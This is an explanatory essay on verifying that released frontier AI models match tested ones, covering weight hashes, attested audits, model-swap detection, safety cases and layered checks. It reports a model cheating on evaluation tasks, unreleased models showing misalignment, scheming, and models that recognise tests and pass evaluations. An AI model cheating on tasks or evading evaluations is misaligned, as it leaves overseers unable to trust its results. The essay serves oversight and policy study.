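A product name is not enough to identify a model. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT on 6 August 2026, paying users got a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, while people using the same model in Codex, the company's coding tool, stayed on an older version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) distinguishes the two versions by month. Similar names can also hide a gap in testing. A forum post, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, notes that OpenAI's published safety report for GPT-5.4 covered the "Thinking" version but not GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI may have tested Pro privately, but the public had no way to know.

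A hash avoids this confusion, and a developer can publish one without revealing the weights, as *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes. But a company could pass a test with a strict filter and loosen the filter the next day without changing the weights. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) therefore suggests that developers also commit to specific versions of their filters, serving code and sampling settings, which control how the software picks each word. They would sign every change in a log that nobody can secretly edit. But any change produces a new hash, whether it corrects a spelling mistake or removes a safeguard, so someone has to decide which changes need a new test.

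Outside testers often get an unfinished model for a short time. SecureBio had two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026, with OpenAI's separate biology filter off. Developers' own tests can also be run on unfinished models. xAI (2025) ran all its reported evaluations of Grok 4 Fast on a "near-final release checkpoint". This is understandable when a launch is close, but the release rule would have required xAI to repeat the tests on the final version.

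In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a system that ties a test result to one exact model. The developer and the auditor each load encrypted files into a sealed part of a processor. The processor runs the tests, then signs a record containing the score and hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The record goes into a public log. The auditor never sees the weights, and the developer cannot train the model on the questions because they are hidden from it.

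The prototype used a compressed model with 8 billion weights, far smaller than a frontier model. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary AI chip, and took about a hundred times as long. Schnabl and colleagues expect AI chips with similar security features to reduce the extra cost to perhaps five times, but at the time those features did not work across several chips, which a large model would require.

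### Is the released model the one that passed?

The same kind of hardware can serve the finished model to the public and sign a record of which weights produced each answer. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that saves time by hashing the weights once, at start-up, and covering a batch of answers with one signature. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of ways to verify AI agreements notes that comparing the tested and deployed models could also catch a developer who submits a weaker model for testing.

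Without the developer's cooperation, the comparison is much harder. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists what a service might secretly substitute for the advertised model: a smaller model, a compressed copy, a version with extra training or a different model altogether. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers an auditor who has a copy of the advertised model but sees only the text the service returns. Swaps are hard to detect when the service makes them for only a small share of requests. If it swapped models for one request in 100, and the auditor could recognise every swapped answer, 300 requests would give a 95% chance of catching at least one. In practice, a single answer is weak evidence of which model wrote it, so the auditor needs many more requests.

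Differences in sampling settings and hidden instructions can also make an honest service look dishonest. The method does not work for closed models, because the auditor has no copy to compare. Baker and colleagues add that a dishonest company might recognise an auditor's questions or internet address and use the approved model only when answering the auditor.

A mismatch can also arise because the parties understood the rules differently. The Decoder reported in April 2025 that Meta had entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, after customising it to appeal to those users. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. It published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and planned to test the standard version. If the dispute had concerned a safety test instead of a popularity ranking, a regulator would have needed the right to demand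 signed records from Meta's servers before the release, because publishing the evidence afterwards would have been too late.

### Unreported models and failed tests

All of this applies only to models that the developer has disclosed. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system for finding the others, in which developers notify a government or international body before a large training run. Cloud companies would check for this notice before renting out chips, much as banks check customers' identities. The system would be weakest for developers that own their chips, because no outside company would check for the notice. Some customers would also avoid the check by renting chips in countries that had not joined.

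Baker and colleagues would also expect cloud companies and governments to report violations, so that a failure to report would suggest complicity. To look for unregistered models, verifiers would still need several of the six layers of verification, which include chip monitoring, interviews and intelligence work.

After a failed test, the developer usually decides what happens. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. The journalist Alex Heath, quoted on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused Astra's training for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold because its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI also extended its internal monitoring around the time of an outside review, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman,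 2026), though some changes were already under way. OpenAI took these steps voluntarily and could reverse them, as with its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Safety cases

A regulator enforcing the release rule would end up with hashes, test scores, chip records and interview notes, none of which answers the question of whether to allow the release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides it into four parts. A short example might be:

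- **Objective:** releasing this model will not enable people with no hacking skills to break into well-defended networks.
- **Scope:** the model and filters with the registered hashes, running on the developer's own servers, for six months.
- **Arguments:** the model could help such people if it had no guardrails, but the filters stop nearly all their requests, and staff quickly suspend accounts that keep trying.
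- **Evidence:** the results of 200 hours of attacks by skilled testers, the filters' error rates and a sample of suspension records.

Reviewers can check each part separately. They might ask whether the testers tried splitting a request across several accounts, or whether suspended users open new ones. They can also ask how confident the developer is. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that a claim such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk" doesn't state this confidence, and recommends expressing it as a probability. If an argument requires three independent steps to hold, and a reviewer is 90% sure of each, the reviewer should be only about 73% sure of the whole argument.

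In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) tested how much outsiders could learn from a published safety case. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. According to DeepMind, to cause such harm a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and some awareness of its own situation, and tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the case.

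Their most serious objection was that severe harm does not always require stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital placed more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, the software had access to an important system and the ordinary controls failed. These were accidents, but a misaligned model with similar access might need only one harmful change to be accepted. CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

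Barrett and colleagues had to choose that threshold because DeepMind's paper did not define severe harm. The paper also left out which tools and guardrails the model had. It covered "internal deployment" but did not specify whether that meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers could not tell whether anyone had used the case to decide on a release. They did not show that Gemini was dangerous, and they praised DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly, but a regulator could not have based a decision on the case as published.

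### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

A developer that writes a safety case just before launch has already paid for the model and wants to sell it, so it has a strong reason to look only for arguments in favour of release. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely justify a decision already made. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think AI companies could end up writing such cases. Britain's nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965, and engineers in industries like this start writing them when a project begins. AI safety cases are mostly written after development, and tend to argue that a model is safe because tests found nothing wrong.

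Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because engineers make careful decisions throughout the design, and testing is only one step. They want AI developers to start the case before training and keep it up to date until they retire the model. A concern about biological weapons could then affect the choice of training data. This is good advice, although engineers know far more about what makes an aircraft safe than about which training decisions prevent hidden aims. A case started early might still contain little about the most worrying risks.

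Another remedy is to have someone argue that the system is dangerous. Some researchers want regulators to read such an argument, called a "risk case", alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have already considered and rejected risk cases. Barrett and colleagues used a smaller version of the idea, drafting several counter-arguments and developing the best three. This seems worth doing in any outside review, because a reviewer who only checks the developer's argument may miss a danger it leaves out.

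### How much do extra checks add?

Suppose a developer plans to release a model that has not passed the tests. The regulator's comparison of server records has a 50% chance of detecting this, an audit has a 40% chance and a whistleblower programme has a 30% chance. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21

so together they detect it 79% of the time, although none of them is reliable alone.

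Suppose there is a 20% chance that something defeats all three checks at once. They can detect the violation only in the other 80% of cases, so the overall chance of detection falls to 0.8 × 0.79, or about 63%. Adding more checks with the same weakness could never raise it above 80%. A fourth such check with a 50% chance of detection would raise it to about 72%. Halving the risk of a shared failure instead would help almost as much, raising it to about 71%.

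Using several checks also increases the risk of false alarms. If each of the three checks wrongly flags an honest developer 5% of the time, at least one will do so about 14% of the time. If the regulator acted only when at least two checks raised an alarm, false accusations would fall to less than 1%, but it would detect only 35% of violations, even without a shared failure. It makes more sense to investigate after one alarm and impose penalties only with stronger evidence.

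These figures apply only when a violation has to get past every check, not when a developer can choose whichever method of cheating is easiest to hide. A developer could also combine methods, such as by doing half of a forbidden training run in a declared data centre and half in a secret one. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check at half the overall limit to address this.

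### What could defeat several checks at once?

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it signed a standard confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block publication of any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions. But if five organisations signed the same terms, OpenAI could stop all five from publishing such conclusions.

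Evaluators may also rely on the same data. METR's own measurement of the model was too uncertain to use, so it relied partly on OpenAI's benchmark scores to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. If those scores were wrong, METR and OpenAI would both have been wrong for the same reason. Similarly, three evaluators with one main funder might all hesitate to publish something that would upset that funder.

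A flaw in one company's secure hardware could affect three steps of the release rule, because the same kind of chip may identify the model, sign its test results and confirm that customers are getting that model. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the process on hardware from several makers, so that people can choose which signature to trust. This makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely, since every machine has to hold the model's weights and a thief needs to break into only one.

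A model that can tell when it is being tested can also make several checks fail at once, because it may pass every behavioural evaluation, no matter how many independent organisations run them. A regulator cannot measure the chance of such a failure precisely, but it can ask which single event would make several checks fail, and choose a next check that would still work if that event happened.

### When one kind of measure weakens the other

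When a law relies on an evaluation result, the scoring method can determine whether a model may be released. Suppose a law banned the release of models with a 50% time horizon above 24 hours. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if it counted the model's attempts to cheat on tasks as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. OpenAI could release the model under the first scoring method but not under the other two. METR considers none of these figures robust.

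A limit on reported incidents could do harm, because a law that punished developers for each incident they reported would give them a reason to stop looking. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and disclosed misconduct by GPT-5.6 Sol, since a company that catches such behaviour might also catch something worse. METR would be more worried if future models appeared to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

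Customers and officials may also stop asking questions once a company passes an audit, even if the model has changed since. METR warned readers not to treat its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as robust formal oversight. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". They propose that every finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. Under their proposal, auditors would set their own criteria instead of accepting the company's, and standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor.

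Equipment for monitoring chips creates a different danger, because a device that records what a data centre computes could reveal customers' private conversations or a rival's research. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also warns that basic facts such as a data centre's location could give away strategic information. Some proposed chips would refuse to run unapproved work, which would let whoever controlled the approvals shut down a competitor. Registering training runs could have a similar effect if it became a licensing system whose requirements only established companies could meet.

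Baker and colleagues propose several protections. Checks would apply only to very large projects, which would exempt most universities and small companies. Secure computers would report only whether the developer had passed. A thousand such answers contain at most 1,000 bits of information, too few to copy even the small model in Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, which takes up about 32 billion bits. Rival states could jointly inspect the monitoring devices for hidden back doors and do the most sensitive checks in a neutral data centre. Disabling chips would require approval from several parties.

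Each protection weakens verification in some way. The limit on scale leaves out dangerous uses of AI that need only a few chips. Inspectors can't tell what went wrong from a bare "fail". If every party has to approve a shutdown, a government that breaks the agreement can veto its own punishment. Requiring only three approvals out of five would remove the veto, but three allied governments could then shut down a rival's data centre even if the rival had followed the rules.
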